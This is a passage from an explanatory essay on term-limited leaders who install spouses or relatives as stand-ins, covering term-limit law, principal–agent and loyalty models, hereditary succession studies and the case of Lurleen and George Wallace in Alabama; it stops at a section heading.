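# Spouses and relatives standing in for term-limited officeholders

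## How a relative can keep a term-limited leader in power

Some leaders who reach the legal limit on their terms in office put forward a spouse, child or sibling for the job, then either govern through that relative or wait for a chance to return. Lurleen Wallace ran for governor of Alabama in 1966 in place of her husband George. Néstor and Cristina Kirchner planned to take turns as president of Argentina. In Nicaragua, Daniel Ortega and his wife Rosario Murillo have held the presidency jointly since 2025. Here, the patron is the leader who must leave office and wants to keep power through someone else, and the stand-in is the person who takes the office on the patron's behalf.

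*The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg, Horley and colleagues, 2020) surveys how presidents have tried to outlast their terms since 2000. It classes the use of a relative under the faithful-agent strategy, in which the outgoing president obeys the constitution but goes on governing through a successor he can control. The successor need not be a relative. The paper's best-known example is Dmitry Medvedev, who held the Russian presidency for Vladimir Putin from 2008 to 2012. That case is so well documented that it is a convenient model for the family versions.

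### What a term limit is for

Ancient Greek cities limited time in office so that many citizens would get a turn at governing. Ginsburg, Melton and Elkins (2011) explain in *On the Evasion of Executive Term Limits* that this reason has faded in larger states, and that modern defenders of term limits worry more about tyranny and unfair elections. Simón Bolívar warned that under a long-serving ruler, the people get used to obeying and the ruler gets used to commanding, though Bolívar changed his mind once he held executive office himself. A president who has enough time in office can also fill the courts and agencies with loyal appointees.

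Any sitting president also has an advantage at the polls through name recognition, media attention and access to state money. In Latin America, sitting presidents had a 90% chance of winning a second consecutive term between 1998 and 2006, according to work by Javier Corrales and Michael Penfold cited in Dixon and Landau's *Constitutional End Games* (2020).

A term limit removes a leader from office, but the leader's appointees, money and famous name do not all leave too. If someone in the same household takes over the office, the leader has complied with the rule and may have kept most of the power its drafters wanted to break up.

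### Consecutive and lifetime limits

A consecutive limit bars a leader after a set number of terms in a row but allows a return after a gap. In 2008, for example, Russia allowed a president two consecutive terms and then required at least one term out of office. A lifetime limit bars the leader permanently. The Twenty-Second Amendment to the US Constitution, for instance, prohibits anyone from being elected president more than twice.

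Lifetime limits are now much more common than consecutive ones. In Dixon and Landau's count of presidential and semi-presidential systems in 2019, 57% barred presidents for life after two terms and another 8% allowed no re-election at all. Only 15% had a purely consecutive limit, 4% had wording that could mean either, and 16% had no limit. But Ginsburg and colleagues found that in constitutions written since 1789, the most common type of limit let a president serve several terms but never two in a row.

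The difference matters a great deal to a patron. Suppose that terms last four years, that the limit is two terms, and that the patron's side wins every election:

| Years | Consecutive limit | Lifetime limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | Patron | Patron |
| 9–12 | Stand-in | Stand-in |
| 13–16 | Patron | Same stand-in, second term |
| 17–20 | Patron | A new stand-in |
| 21–24 | Stand-in | The new stand-in, second term |

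Under the consecutive limit, the patron holds office for sixteen of the twenty-four years and needs a stand-in for only one term at a time. The arrangement is weakest in year 12, when the stand-in could lawfully run again and has to choose not to. Under the lifetime limit, the patron is out of office from year 9 onwards, however loyal the stand-in is. Any power the patron still has depends on the stand-in's continued obedience, and in year 17 the patron must find another person who will obey just as well.

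The wording of a term limit can affect how many stand-ins a leader needs. Panama's constitution bans consecutive terms and requires a former president to sit out two terms. A leader there would need two different stand-ins in a row, because the first could not serve a second consecutive term.

Dixon and Landau prefer consecutive term limits, which let a president return after a term out of office, to lifetime bans. A president facing a lifetime ban gains little by complying and is certain to lose office, so he has a strong incentive to amend the constitution or put pressure on the courts instead. A president who may return is more likely to leave. They also expect a term out of office to weaken him, because he loses the advantages of incumbency and others in his party have time to build their own reputations. A stand-in threatens this second benefit by keeping the former president close to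 power and rivals in his party out of the job. Dixon and Landau call this the problem of "shadow presidents" and say that consecutive limits need supporting rules against proxy rule by family members or close associates.

The Moscow Times' *Putin's Bag of Tricks* (2011) made a similar complaint when Putin was preparing to return to the presidency. He had kept to the letter of the two-term rule, but the newspaper doubted that the rule was meant to let former presidents return through secret deals with their successors.

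### A stand-in who holds the seat

In the simplest arrangement, the stand-in holds the office while the patron governs from somewhere else. In Russia, Putin reached the end of his second term in 2008 and endorsed Medvedev, who had never run in an election. Versteeg and colleagues judge that Medvedev could not have won without him. Putin became prime minister, and observers thought he had more influence than the president, citing the handling of the war in Georgia and the financial crisis. During Medvedev's term, an amendment lengthened the presidential term from four years to six, and in 2012 Putin returned to the presidency.

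To govern through a stand-in, the patron needs a position of influence and ideally a legal way to return to office. The Russian premiership suited Putin while he waited to return to the presidency because it had no term limit and, as Ginsburg and colleagues note, answered to a legislature that his own party controlled. Most patrons have no post as convenient. A patron married to the stand-in may not need a formal post, since the two can talk at home, but without one he has no authority of his own to fall back on if the stand-in stops listening.

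The patron's votes also have to transfer to the successor, and they do so only in part. Dixon and Landau report figures by Gideon Maltz for African elections between 1992 and 2006, in which sitting presidents won re-election 93% of the time, while new candidates from the outgoing president's party won 52%. In the continent's more competitive systems, the gap was narrower, at 64% against 50%. These figures cover successors of every kind, so they are only a rough guide to how a wife or son would do. A shared surname might carry over more of the vote, or it might put voters off.

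Kenya in 2002 shows how the choice of candidate can go wrong. President Daniel arap Moi had been in power since 1978 and could not get his term limit amended. He chose Uhuru Kenyatta, who was in his early forties and new to politics. Kenyatta was the son of a former president but was not related to Moi, who thought he could "be guided". Senior figures in the ruling party, angry at being passed over, left and joined the opposition, which won both the presidency and parliament. According to Dixon and Landau, many commentators believe that Moi picked Kenyatta because a weak candidate would depend on him. If so, Moi faced a problem common to all patrons, because an inexperienced successor is easier to control but harder to elect.

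Choosing a relative as successor can offend the leader's party. In Zimbabwe, Robert Mugabe's party turned against him when he chose his wife, Grace, to succeed him, and he lost office in 2017. The law may also prohibit a relative from running. Guatemala's constitution bars close relatives of the sitting president, by blood or marriage, from running for the presidency. In March 2011, President Álvaro Colom's wife, Sandra Torres, announced that she would run to succeed him and that the couple were divorcing. The Supreme Court kept her off the ballot, ruling that they had divorced only to get around the ban.

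A patron with a suitable post and a winning candidate still needs the stand-in to obey and, if the patron plans to return, to leave on time. Versteeg and colleagues describe this as a classic principal–agent problem, in which it is hard to get someone who acts for you to act in your interest when you cannot fully watch or punish them. Patrons turn to relatives hoping that family will stay loyal.

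### Taking turns

Alternation means that two people take turns in one office so that neither reaches the limit on consecutive terms. If the limit is two terms in a row, a couple who swapped after each four-year term could in principle hold the office for as long as they kept winning elections.

Alternating in office requires more of both partners than having one stand in for a single term. Each must be able to win a national election, and each must repeatedly give up the office on schedule while legally free to stay. It also becomes harder to say who is the patron and who is the stand-in, because the partner now out of office as patron was the stand-in four years ago. Alternation depends on the limit applying only to consecutive terms, since a lifetime limit eventually makes both partners ineligible.

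Argentina's rule on succession covers the vice-president as well as the president, to stop the two from succeeding each other in turn. But it does not apply to a president's spouse who has held neither office.

The legal scholar Akhil Reed Amar has described how a stand-in arrangement might work even under the American lifetime limit, which restricts how often a person can be elected president. As Versteeg and colleagues summarise his argument, a president would step down before the end of the first term, become vice-president by appointment, win the next election as vice-president, return to the presidency, and then win re-election as president. Two partners might hold power for up to sixteen years this way, but at every swap one of them would have to give up the country's most powerful office voluntarily.

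### Sharing office

The leader can also stay in office and make the relative vice-president or co-president. In Azerbaijan, President Ilham Aliyev's wife is vice-president and would take over if he died.

A patron who shares office with a relative must still be free to remain. This usually means dealing with the term limit beforehand, as Azerbaijan did when it abolished its limit by constitutional amendment in 2009. Sharing office protects against the patron's illness or death, because the relative can take over before an outsider has a chance to. The patron's ability to transfer votes to the relative matters less here, at least at first, because the patron can still head the ticket. The patron does need a relative who will wait and who will not use a high post to build a separate following. Unlike a temporary stand-in, the relative is not expected to leave later.

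### Seat, control and return

People who say that such a scheme "worked" may mean that the family kept the seat, that the patron kept control of the government, or that the patron got the office back. Putin achieved the last two with no family involved. In other cases, the scheme worked in one of these senses but not another.

Azerbaijan's 2003 succession kept the presidency in the Aliyev family for many years, but it offers almost no evidence that a patron can govern through his son. Heydar Aliyev, the president and by then gravely ill, made his son Ilham prime minister in August 2003. Ilham won a fraudulent presidential election that October and took office on October 31. His father died in mid-December. Versteeg and colleagues count this as a success for the faithful-agent strategy, while conceding that it is a borderline case between evading a term limit and passing power down a generation.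 Heydar was undergoing treatment in the United States during his last weeks, and they think it unlikely that he was directing the government even then.

A patron may also give up control and settle for personal safety. Carnegie Endowment (2018), discussing how Putin might one day hand over power, described how Boris Yeltsin handed the whole presidency to Putin. The handover protected Yeltsin but gave no guarantees to the many people who depended on him, and Putin became a full ruler only by breaking earlier agreements with them.

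Election results show who holds a seat and whether a former leader has regained it. Whether the leader kept control in the meantime is harder to establish, because that requires knowing who made the decisions. A family's long hold on a seat is therefore weak evidence that the former leader was still in charge. Findings on these three outcomes differ across the histories of Alabama, Argentina and Nicaragua and the statistics on local offices.

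### Whether a stand-in is a proxy

A relative's role as a stand-in is often clear from the circumstances. Calling the relative a "proxy" also claims that they carry out someone else's wishes in office, and that claim needs evidence in each case.

Versteeg and colleagues count a succession as evasion only when people in the country widely regard the successor as easy to control, and they give being a close relative as one reason people might think so. This is a sensible way to list suspected cases, but the list cannot show that relatives are obedient, because they were included partly for being relatives. Every leader in the survey who tried to overstay was a man, so the question of obedience tends to arise about wives, and people can easily assume without evidence that a wife acts for her husband.

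The survey presents Sandra Torres's 2011 candidacy as an attempt by her husband, Colom, to get round his term limit, and the Supreme Court's ruling supports the view that their divorce was a device. The ruling does not establish who would have governed if she had won. In 2015, still divorced and now legally free to run, she stood for president again and lost. Colom had been out of office for more than three years by then, so she had no seat to hold for him. Her second campaign suggests that she wanted the presidency for herself, and perhaps had wanted it in 2011 too. To call her a proxy confidently, we would need to know who chose her programme and advisers in 2011, and what she did when she and Colom disagreed.

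## Why a relative is chosen, and when interests stay aligned

A patron's plan depends on alignment, the degree to which the stand-in wants to do, and does, what the patron would want done. A stand-in may act as the patron wants without wanting to, for example by giving up the job out of fear when they would rather keep it.

### Why the patron cannot enforce the bargain

Employers handle the principal–agent problem by watching their staff, rewarding results and dismissing people who disobey. A sitting president can do the same with a minister. But if the minister becomes president as a stand-in, the minister gains the power of dismissal, command of the police, the choice of prosecutors and control of much of the budget. The former president would need these powers to punish disloyalty.

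The patron also gives up the office first and then has to wait years for the stand-in to return the favor, and no court will enforce a private promise to hand back a presidency. Meanwhile, he knows less than he did in office, because officials now brief the stand-in.

The political scientist Scott Gehlbach has described work in progress with Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja that models a dictator and his right-hand man as principal and agent. Unusually, the agent in their model can try to become the principal, which in their setting takes a coup. A stand-in can do this much more easily because she already holds the office lawfully and, where the law allows her another term, can refuse to return it by running again.

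The patron may still lead the party, have friends in the courts or be more popular than the stand-in. These advantages tend to fade as people who owed their jobs to him come to depend on the stand-in. He therefore has good reason to look for someone who would give the office back with little pressure, which is why Versteeg and colleagues call a family member a "potential workaround."

### What ties a relative to the patron

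Married couples usually share their money, so if the patron's return brings a salary, an official residence or bribes, his spouse gets most of the benefit. A brother has his own household and may get little of it. A grown child is somewhere in between, living separately but expecting to inherit.

A couple with children together also have the same heirs, so a fortune or political machine built by either will pass to the same people. A brother in office may want to hand the seat to his own son instead of returning it to the patron's side of the family. The conflict is milder with a grown child, though the child may still care more about their own children than about their siblings.

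The family name helps the patron's voters recognise the stand-in, and *The Logic of Hereditary Rule* cites research that found family connections to be a political advantage. Sons and brothers usually have the name from birth, so it gives no reason to prefer a spouse. The name can also lose votes. Versteeg and colleagues think that Hillary Clinton's connection to her husband hurt her as a candidate, although they do not regard the Clintons as a case of term-limit evasion. A famous name can also weaken the patron's control, because a stand-in who has one may be able to win again after quarrelling with the patron, while an unknown ally would need the patron's endorsement again.

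If both spouses signed the same papers or used the same bank accounts, an opponent's victory might put both on trial, so each has a reason to keep the other in power. A brother or child who stayed out of the family's business has less to fear. Even a spouse's loyalty is not assured, because a president with influence over prosecutors might protect herself and leave the patron exposed to prosecution.

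Affection gives the relative a reason to want the patron to succeed, regardless of any financial incentive. It varies so much between families that it is hard to say whether a spouse or a child would feel more of it. Knowing a relative for years also helps the patron choose. After thirty years of marriage, he should have a fair idea of how his spouse behaves under pressure, and if they still live together, he will probably notice early if the spouse has a change of mind. He may know his brother's character just as well but see him only a few times a year.

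A spouse shares more of the officeholder's money, heirs and daily life than a brother or grown child does, and often more of the legal danger. But a couple can divorce, and they then no longer share a household or much of their wealth.

History gives some reason to be wary of brothers. Brownlee (2007), in *Hereditary Succession in Modern Autocracies*, lists three cases in which a male relative other than a son moved against a ruler. In the Dominican Republic, Rafael Trujillo's brother plotted to seize power in the mid-1930s, and Trujillo repeatedly posted him abroad. Teodoro Obiang overthrew his uncle in Equatorial Guinea in 1979. Hafez al-Assad of Syria survived a coup attempt by his brother Rifaat in 1983 and sent him into exile. These cases show that kinship doesn't guarantee loyalty, but they don't show how often brothers rebel, because Brownlee chose them as examples of rebellion.

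*Blood Is Thicker than Water* (Kokkonen, Krishnarajan and colleagues, 2021) covers 27 European monarchies in the medieval and early modern periods and finds that relatives protected monarchs against the elite. Female relatives lowered the risk of losing the throne to either family members or outsiders, while male relatives mainly lowered the risk from outsiders. Women in these monarchies seldom had a strong claim to the throne, so they had less to gain from a coup. A wife who has won a presidential election has a great deal to gain by staying in office, so the finding does not show that wives are safer stand-ins than brothers.

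### A condition for handing the office back

A simple condition brings these ties together. It is only an illustration, and the numbers below are invented. The stand-in hands the office back if

sG + qP ≥ K

where:

- G is the patron's gain from returning to office;
- s is the share of that gain the stand-in enjoys, between 0 and 1;
- P is the cost to the stand-in of the punishment for refusing;
- q is the probability that the punishment happens;
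- K is the value to the stand-in of keeping the office.

The left side is the stand-in's share of the patron's success plus the expected punishment she avoids by cooperating. Shared money, shared heirs and affection all raise s, and q is higher when the patron still controls the party.

Suppose that G, P and K are all 10.

| Situation | s | q | G | sG + qP | What the stand-in does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
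| Political ally | 0.1 | 0.3 | 10 | 4 | Keeps the office |
| Spouse | 0.9 | 0.3 | 10 | 12 | Returns it |
| Estranged spouse | 0.5 | 0.3 | 10 | 8 | Keeps it |
| Spouse, when the patron can no longer punish | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 9 | Keeps it |
| Spouse, after the patron's death | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 | 3 | Keeps it |

With these numbers, the ally returns the office only if the chance of punishment is at least 90%, while the spouse needs a chance of only 10%. A patron who chooses his spouse can lose most of his power to punish and still get the office back. He cannot lose all of it, because even a spouse who enjoys nine-tenths of his gain would slightly prefer to keep the job.

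Estrangement lowers s, and if the chance of punishment stays at 30%, the spouse returns the office only while s is at least 0.7. Separate money and separate circles of advisers might be enough to push a couple below that, even without a divorce. We can't measure s for a real couple, so we don't know whether most political spouses are above or below such a threshold.

After the patron's death, G is zero because he can no longer return. In the last row, the spouse keeps the office even on the generous assumption that his allies could still punish her as easily as he could.

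The condition does not cover the stand-in's own death. If she dies in office, she cannot choose to hand the seat back, and it goes to whoever the law names as successor, who may have no tie to the patron. A perfectly loyal spouse in poor health could therefore be a worse choice than a healthy, moderately loyal ally.

Allies sometimes cooperate if the patron stays strong enough, as Putin did during Medvedev's presidency. In Singapore, Lee Kuan Yew handed the premiership to Goh Chok Tong, who was not a relative, and Lee's son later took over from Goh. Brownlee quotes an observer who said a decade after the handover that some people still saw Goh as "functioning virtually on probation". In both cases a high q could make up for a low s.

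A stand-in who keeps the office is not always disloyal. If the patron has become unpopular and has only an even chance of winning, his expected gain from running falls from 10 to 5. The spouse's total is then 7.5 and she runs again, but the patron may well agree that she should. A historian would need to know what the patron wanted at the time to tell disloyalty from a joint decision.

It is also harder for a patron to make a stand-in obey while in office than to make her give the office back. A refusal to step aside is public, but she can appoint her own officials or delay a policy without the patron noticing. She is unlikely to be punished for such small departures, so she might govern much as she likes for four years and still leave on schedule. Under a lifetime limit the patron cannot return to office, and can hope only for obedience during the stand-in's term.

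### The cost of choosing for loyalty

A patron who insists on a relative can choose only from his spouse and perhaps a handful of siblings and grown children, and the most capable of them is unlikely to match the most capable politician in his party.

Dictators face a related problem when choosing subordinates. "Dictators and Their Viziers", by the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, models a ruler whose adviser could join a plot against him. Gehlbach credits it as the first model of the trade-off between loyalty and competence in autocracies. A capable adviser is better at judging which plotters are likely to succeed, so he is more dangerous when the ruler is weak. An insecure ruler may therefore choose a less capable adviser.

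The argument is a mathematical model and does not by itself establish how real dictators choose. One of its two authors, writing in The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), called it a "toy model" that gives a rough idea of how things work but is often impractical for precise estimates and forecasts. *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (Zakharov 2016) offers a rival explanation for the same pattern. In its model, the subordinate chooses how loyal to be, and the ruler's survival depends on that choice. A capable subordinate can expect a good job under the next ruler and so has less reason to defend this one. A mediocre loyalist in high office would fit either model.

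Relatives may partly escape this trade-off. In both models, the weaker subordinate is loyal because he would gain less from betrayal. A spouse may be loyal because she shares the patron's gains, even if she is very capable, so the patron might get both loyalty and ability. But her ability also improves her prospects without him. A skilled politician can expect to win again and do more with the office, which raises K in the condition.

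In a later model by Egorov and Sonin, repression reduces the threat to a ruler but gives him more to lose if he falls, so he puts more weight on loyalty than on competence. If the same reasoning holds for leaders facing a term limit, those who expect prison after leaving office should be the most likely to choose a relative, even one voters do not much like.

### When an heir becomes a rival

The political scientist John Herz pointed out in 1952 that a dictator who names a successor gives that person a reason to get rid of him. The heir gains at once if the ruler dies or falls, and being the heir attracts supporters. Herz called this the crown-prince problem. *Last Step to the Throne* describes a similar dilemma, in which an heir needs enough power to take over smoothly but may take over early if given too much.

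Leaving the succession open is dangerous too. Kokkonen and Sundell (2014), in *Delivering Stability*, explain that an ageing ruler's supporters will start preparing for a struggle if they cannot see who will reward them after his death. The economist Gordon Tullock proposed in 1987 that a son solves both problems, because the supporters know who comes next and the son, being young, "is wise to simply wait for his father to die". A brother of nearly the same age has less reason to wait, since he might die before the ruler does.

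Kokkonen and Sundell tested the idea on 961 monarchs in 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. They compared primogeniture, where the eldest son inherits, with elective monarchy and with agnatic seniority, where the ruler's eldest brother comes first. They counted a monarch as deposed if domestic opponents murdered him or forced him to abdicate, or if he died in a civil war.

| | Primogeniture | Election | Agnatic seniority |
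|---|---|---|---|
| Number of monarchs | 451 | 386 | 124 |
| Share deposed | 16% | 49% | 57% |
| Average reign (years) | 21.6 | 12.4 | 9.1 |
| Average age gap to successor (years) | 22.3 | 15.3 | 9.6 |

The share of rulers deposed, divided by the average length of a reign, gives roughly 0.7 depositions per hundred years of rule under primogeniture, 4 under election and 6 under seniority. Seniority also makes it clear who comes next, so a known heir was not enough to keep these rulers safe, which fits Tullock's point about age.

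The main reason for doubt is that Europe was becoming safer for monarchs anyway. Manuel Eisner, whom Kokkonen and Sundell cite, found that murders of rulers fell from 1.1 per hundred years of rule in the eleventh century to 0.19 in the eighteenth, while primogeniture was spreading. Kokkonen and Sundell allow for the general trend and for the rise of parliaments, and still find a substantially lower risk under primogeniture. They could not directly test whether heirs were willing to wait, because they usually knew who had inherited but not who had been waiting to inherit. Wang (2018) found similar evidence in China, where a steady supply of male heirs reduced palace coups.

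Herz and Tullock were concerned with an heir who tries to take power too early, whereas a patron worries about a stand-in who stays too long. Age matters in both cases. A son who becomes president at 35 can return the office to his father and reasonably expect another turn, but a wife of 60 who returns it to a husband of 62 may never hold it again. Suppose the son's share of his father's gain is only 0.5, so returning the office is worth a total of 8 to him. He keeps the office if staying is worth 10, but returns it if the prospect of a later turn reduces the value of staying now to 7. A wife's closer ties to her husband may therefore be offset by her having less time to wait, so it is unclear from theory alone whether a wife or a young son is the safer choice.

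### When a party will accept a relative

The patron's allies must also accept the relative, at least enough to campaign for them. Brownlee tests Tullock's claim that elites sometimes want a hereditary succession because a fight over the leadership could cost them their positions. He argues that this depends on whether the ruling party existed before the ruler. If it did, it has already chosen a leader and can do so again. If the party formed around him, its members have never settled a succession among themselves, and his son is an obvious person to agree on.

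Among 258 non-monarchical autocrats who held power for at least three years after the Second World War, Brownlee found 22 cases in which hereditary succession was possible. In seven of these, the ruler predated the party. Five of those rulers groomed a son, and all five sons took office. In the other 15 cases, the party predated the ruler, and only three sons took office. A rule predicting that a son would succeed if the ruler predated the party, and would not otherwise, would be correct in 17 of the 22 cases, or 77%.

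Weak state institutions are not an adequate alternative explanation. Singapore and Taiwan both had hereditary successions, yet they were at the top of a ranking of states by bureaucratic quality. The Dominican Republic and Haiti were among the most personal regimes in the same ranking.

Still, 22 cases are not many. If two of the five sons had failed, the success rate among rulers who came before their party would fall from 71% to 43%. Brownlee left out Nicolae Ceaușescu's Romania and Saddam Hussein's Iraq, where a son was the likely heir but the regime fell for other reasons. He also left out Haiti, although including it would have strengthened his result. A more basic difficulty is that a ruler who builds his own party may be more powerful than one who rises through an existing party, and so might have been able to impose a son on any party.

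The study also offers little evidence about whether a relative will obey the patron he or she replaces. In Syria and Togo, for example, the son took over after his father died, so his father's wishes no longer mattered. Brownlee's cases concern sons in autocracies, and a wife running in a competitive election might meet more or less resistance. His argument does fit the trouble Moi and Mugabe had with their parties.

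### Predictions for the cases

If the theory is right, the histories of term-limited leaders and their relatives should show several patterns:

- A spouse should return the office more readily than an unrelated ally would, provided the couple are still close and the patron can still win. Signs of estrangement should come before a refusal.
- A patron with a party or a large personal following should keep more control than one who relies on the marriage alone. As his following shrinks, the stand-in should begin to appoint her own people.
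- When the patron dies, the stand-in should try to keep the office. If she then changes course sharply, his influence was probably real. If little changes, she may have been pursuing her own policies all along.
- When the stand-in dies or becomes too ill to govern, the patron should lose control quickly unless the next in line is also loyal to him.
- Relatives should be more common as candidates in parties that the patron built himself, and among patrons who fear prosecution.
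- Brothers should break away more often than spouses. Young sons and daughters should be more willing to give the office back than their weaker financial ties would suggest.

Several cases of spouses keeping the office against the wishes of a living, popular patron would be strong evidence against the theory. A spouse handing the office back on time would be weaker evidence for it, since she may never have wanted the job.

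## Alabama, 1966–1971: Lurleen Wallace for George Wallace

Alabama's 1901 constitution barred governors from serving consecutive terms. A former governor could return after four years out of office, but by 1965 only Bibb Graves and Jim Folsom had done so. George Wallace, who won the governorship in 1962 as the most extreme segregationist in the race, had to leave office in January 1967 and could not return until January 1971.

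That was too late for his plans. In 1964 he had entered three Democratic presidential primaries, taking 43% of the vote in Maryland and about a third in both Indiana and Wisconsin. He meant to run for president again in 1968 as a third-party candidate. He could have run for the US Senate in the meantime and would probably have won. But according to Time's *Wallace for President*, written as the fight over his term limit began, he decided that an established governor would be a stronger candidate than a new senator.

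### The fight over succession in 1965

Wallace first tried to change the rule by calling the legislature into special session on 30 September 1965 to consider an amendment allowing a second consecutive term. He used state money to buy half an hour of television and radio time to argue for it. The lower house, under its Speaker, Albert Brewer, passed the amendment 74 to 23.

Bob Gilchrist led a filibuster in the state senate, introducing a pile of unrelated bills and promising to discuss each in detail. Wallace's side could find only 18 votes to end the debate, six short of the required two-thirds, according to Time's *Wallace's Pottage*. His supporters asked the Alabama Supreme Court to lower the requirement to three-fifths, or 21 votes, but the court refused by six to one. *The 1965 special succession session*, by the columnist and former state legislator Flowers (2020), gives the original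 requirement as 21 votes. Time's figure is probably right, since it dates from the week of the ruling and explains why Wallace went to court.

The senators who stopped Wallace had political as well as constitutional motives. Many were loyal to Ryan deGraffenried, the runner-up in 1962, who was already campaigning for the 1966 election. *Time* instead credited supporters of John Patterson, a former governor who also hoped to succeed Wallace. On either account, the term limit survived because other politicians who wanted the job had allies in the senate.

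Wallace toured the senators' districts and threatened to cancel their road projects. The state controlled the wholesale liquor trade, and six daily newspapers that opposed him lost their liquor advertising contracts. The senate still refused, and he gave up on 22 October. But none of the senators who had opposed him returned after the 1966 election, as some did not run and the rest lost.

### Choosing Lurleen

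The following month, Time's *The Lurleen Gambit* reported that Wallace was thinking of running his wife instead. Even his friends advised against it. The *Montgomery Advertiser*, normally his most loyal newspaper, suggested he take a break from office and come back later.

This was reasonable advice under a limit on consecutive terms, since a governor as popular as Wallace had a good chance of winning in 1970 whoever held the office in between. He needed a stand-in because the years he would have to sit out included the 1968 presidential election.

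On 9 February 1966, deGraffenried died when his small plane crashed near Fort Payne on the way to a campaign event. Flowers argued in the Atmore Advance's *Tragic death blew 1966 race wide open* (2014) that deGraffenried would have won easily, that Lurleen would not have run against him, and that her candidacy had until then been a joke among George's friends. The last claim seems to conflict with Time's report the previous autumn that George was already seriously considering the plan. But he was also still considering a Senate run, so the crash may have settled his choice.

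Lurleen Wallace was 39 and had never held office. She had married George at 16, when she was a dime-store clerk, and had raised four children while he campaigned. She had also just been treated for uterine cancer, with radiation in December and a hysterectomy in January.

George presented Lurleen as his candidate in the chamber of the state house of representatives, after pledging not to use state facilities to keep himself in power. Time reported that he promised voters, "I will make the policy decisions during her term of office." Lurleen spoke for 21 minutes and assured the crowd she did not intend to do the governing herself.

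Miriam "Ma" Ferguson had set a precedent in Texas, where she won the governorship in 1924 on behalf of her husband James. The legislature had impeached him in 1917 and barred him from holding office again, whereas Wallace faced a term limit and could run again after waiting four years.

George Wallace's openness also helped win votes. An inexperienced candidate can put voters off, as Moi found in Kenya, but Alabama's voters could overlook Lurleen's inexperience because George had told them he would be in charge. Campaign stamps carried his picture, and the slogan was "Two Governors, One Cause". At early rallies she read a few prepared remarks and then introduced George, who gave the main speech. Later she began to speak without notes, sometimes when he was not there.

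Brewer had also considered running for governor in 1966, but when Lurleen entered the race he saw no chance of beating her and ran for lieutenant governor instead. Wallace therefore had an experienced ally who wanted the job, although we don't know whether Wallace considered backing him.

Lurleen won the Democratic primary in May with 480,841 votes, or 54%. She needed no runoff despite facing nine opponents, including two former governors. The runner-up, Attorney General Richmond Flowers, had 19%. Democratic nominees in Alabama often faced little opposition in the general election, but this time the Republicans ran a serious candidate, Congressman James Martin, who called her a "proxy". She beat him in November, 63% to 31%.

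Few officeholders have probably passed their votes to a stand-in as successfully as George Wallace did. The result does not show how Lurleen Wallace would have done if she had claimed to be running for herself.

### What the governorship was worth to the 1968 campaign

While Wallace was governor, his finance director, Seymore Trammell, collected kickbacks from companies with state contracts, which PBS's *George Wallace and His Circle* describes as a steady source of campaign funds. Kickbacks also went into the 1968 presidential campaign, but contractors were probably not its main source of money. According to PBS's *1968 Campaign*, most of the nine million dollars it raised came in contributions of under fifty dollars.

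State employees and equipment could also be useful. The Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC, 1967) accused Wallace of buying a $250,000 aeroplane with state funds during his own term and using it for speaking trips outside Alabama. It said he took state troopers, publicity staff and appointed officials with him at the state's expense. SNCC was a civil rights organisation that bitterly opposed Wallace, so its accusations need some caution. But the Encyclopedia of Alabama's *Lurleen B. Wallace (1967-68)* agrees on the general point that public resources subsidised his presidential campaigns, and says he ran his wife for governor to keep his access to those resources.

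Having his wife as governor served George Wallace's campaign better than having a friendly successor would have. A friendly successor might have kept his supporters in their jobs but would have had less reason to let him use state employees as campaign staff.

### Two governors in the capitol

Lurleen took office in January 1967. George became her special assistant at a dollar a year and moved into an office across the hall. His staff stayed on and called the couple Governor Lurleen and Governor George. The National Governors Association's *George Corley Wallace* credits him with most of the important executive decisions during her term. He had no legal authority to make them, but the people who carried them out had worked for him for four years, and his wife did not object.

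Lurleen Wallace continued George Wallace's policy on segregation and used legal tactics to resist federal guidelines for integrating schools. She supported segregation herself, so this is weak evidence that she was obeying him.

In February 1967, after reading a news story about overcrowding, Lurleen Wallace visited two state mental institutions in Tuscaloosa, Bryce and Partlow. She left visibly shaken and called for more beds, more staff and renovation of the old hospital. She also wanted better state parks after seeing Kentucky's, and she endorsed reforms in care for the elderly. The legislature passed a $43 million bond issue for these projects in March, and voters approved it in December.

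The *Lurleen Wallace* page on Bhamwiki, a local-history wiki, calls her work for the mental institutions her most notable independent action, but describes it as an attempt to get her husband to increase their funding. If that is right, she still needed his agreement on the issue she cared about most.

The Encyclopedia of Alabama gives two different impressions of who was governing. Its entry on Lurleen reports that many people saw George making the decisions, but adds that her governorship was "not simply rule by proxy". Its entry on him, *George C. Wallace (1963-67, 1971-79, 1983-87)*, calls him the "de facto governor" during her term. The two are compatible if George decided whatever mattered to his career and Lurleen had some freedom elsewhere. Neither entry describes her overruling him on something he wanted. Hospitals and parks did him no political harm and may have helped him, so they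 are a poor test of what she would have done in a disagreement.

Five months into Lurleen Wallace's term, her cancer returned, and she began long periods of treatment in Houston. George could make her decisions for her, but he depended on her surviving and returning to Alabama regularly, since the law did not allow her to be out of the state for more than 20 days at a time. While she was away, a caretaker government ran the state and he campaigned for president. In November 1967, weak and in pain, she joined him in California as he qualified for the ballot there.

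During her administration, the legislature also passed the constitutional amendment George had failed to get in 1965, which allowed governors a second consecutive term. His old opponents had left the senate by then. Voters ratified the amendment in 1968.

### What George knew in 1961

Doctors had first seen signs of Lurleen's cancer in April 1961, when they delivered her fourth child by caesarean section. They told George, but not her, about the suspicious tissue. She received no follow-up treatment and did not learn she had cancer until November 1965, after she saw a doctor about abnormal bleeding.

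Accounts differ on who decided to keep Lurleen's cancer from her. The Encyclopedia of Alabama blames the doctors for withholding the information and neglecting her treatment. According to the scholarly book *Lurleen Burns Wallace*, the doctors followed the custom of the time and told her husband, who consulted his political advisers but not her. Bhamwiki says George insisted that nobody tell her. It adds that she was furious in 1965 when one of his staff told her he had discussed her cancer with them during the 1962 campaign, though that last detail rests on a weaker source. All three agree that George knew for more than four years and that she did not.

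A stand-in may serve a patron's interests even when the patron disregards the stand-in's, as George's behaviour shows. Lurleen agreed to run within months of a diagnosis he had helped to hide from her, and many people believed that she did so out of misplaced loyalty and at the risk of her life. She already had reason to be disloyal. Before he became governor, she suspected him of adultery and threatened a divorce that would have ended his career, but he talked her out of it.

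A patron would seem to have a selfish reason to look after a stand-in's health, but in 1961 George had no way of knowing that he would need Lurleen as governor. By 1966 he knew that she had been ill and had her run anyway. Earlier treatment might have prolonged her life, and therefore his control, though we can't tell whether it would have worked.

### Brewer takes over

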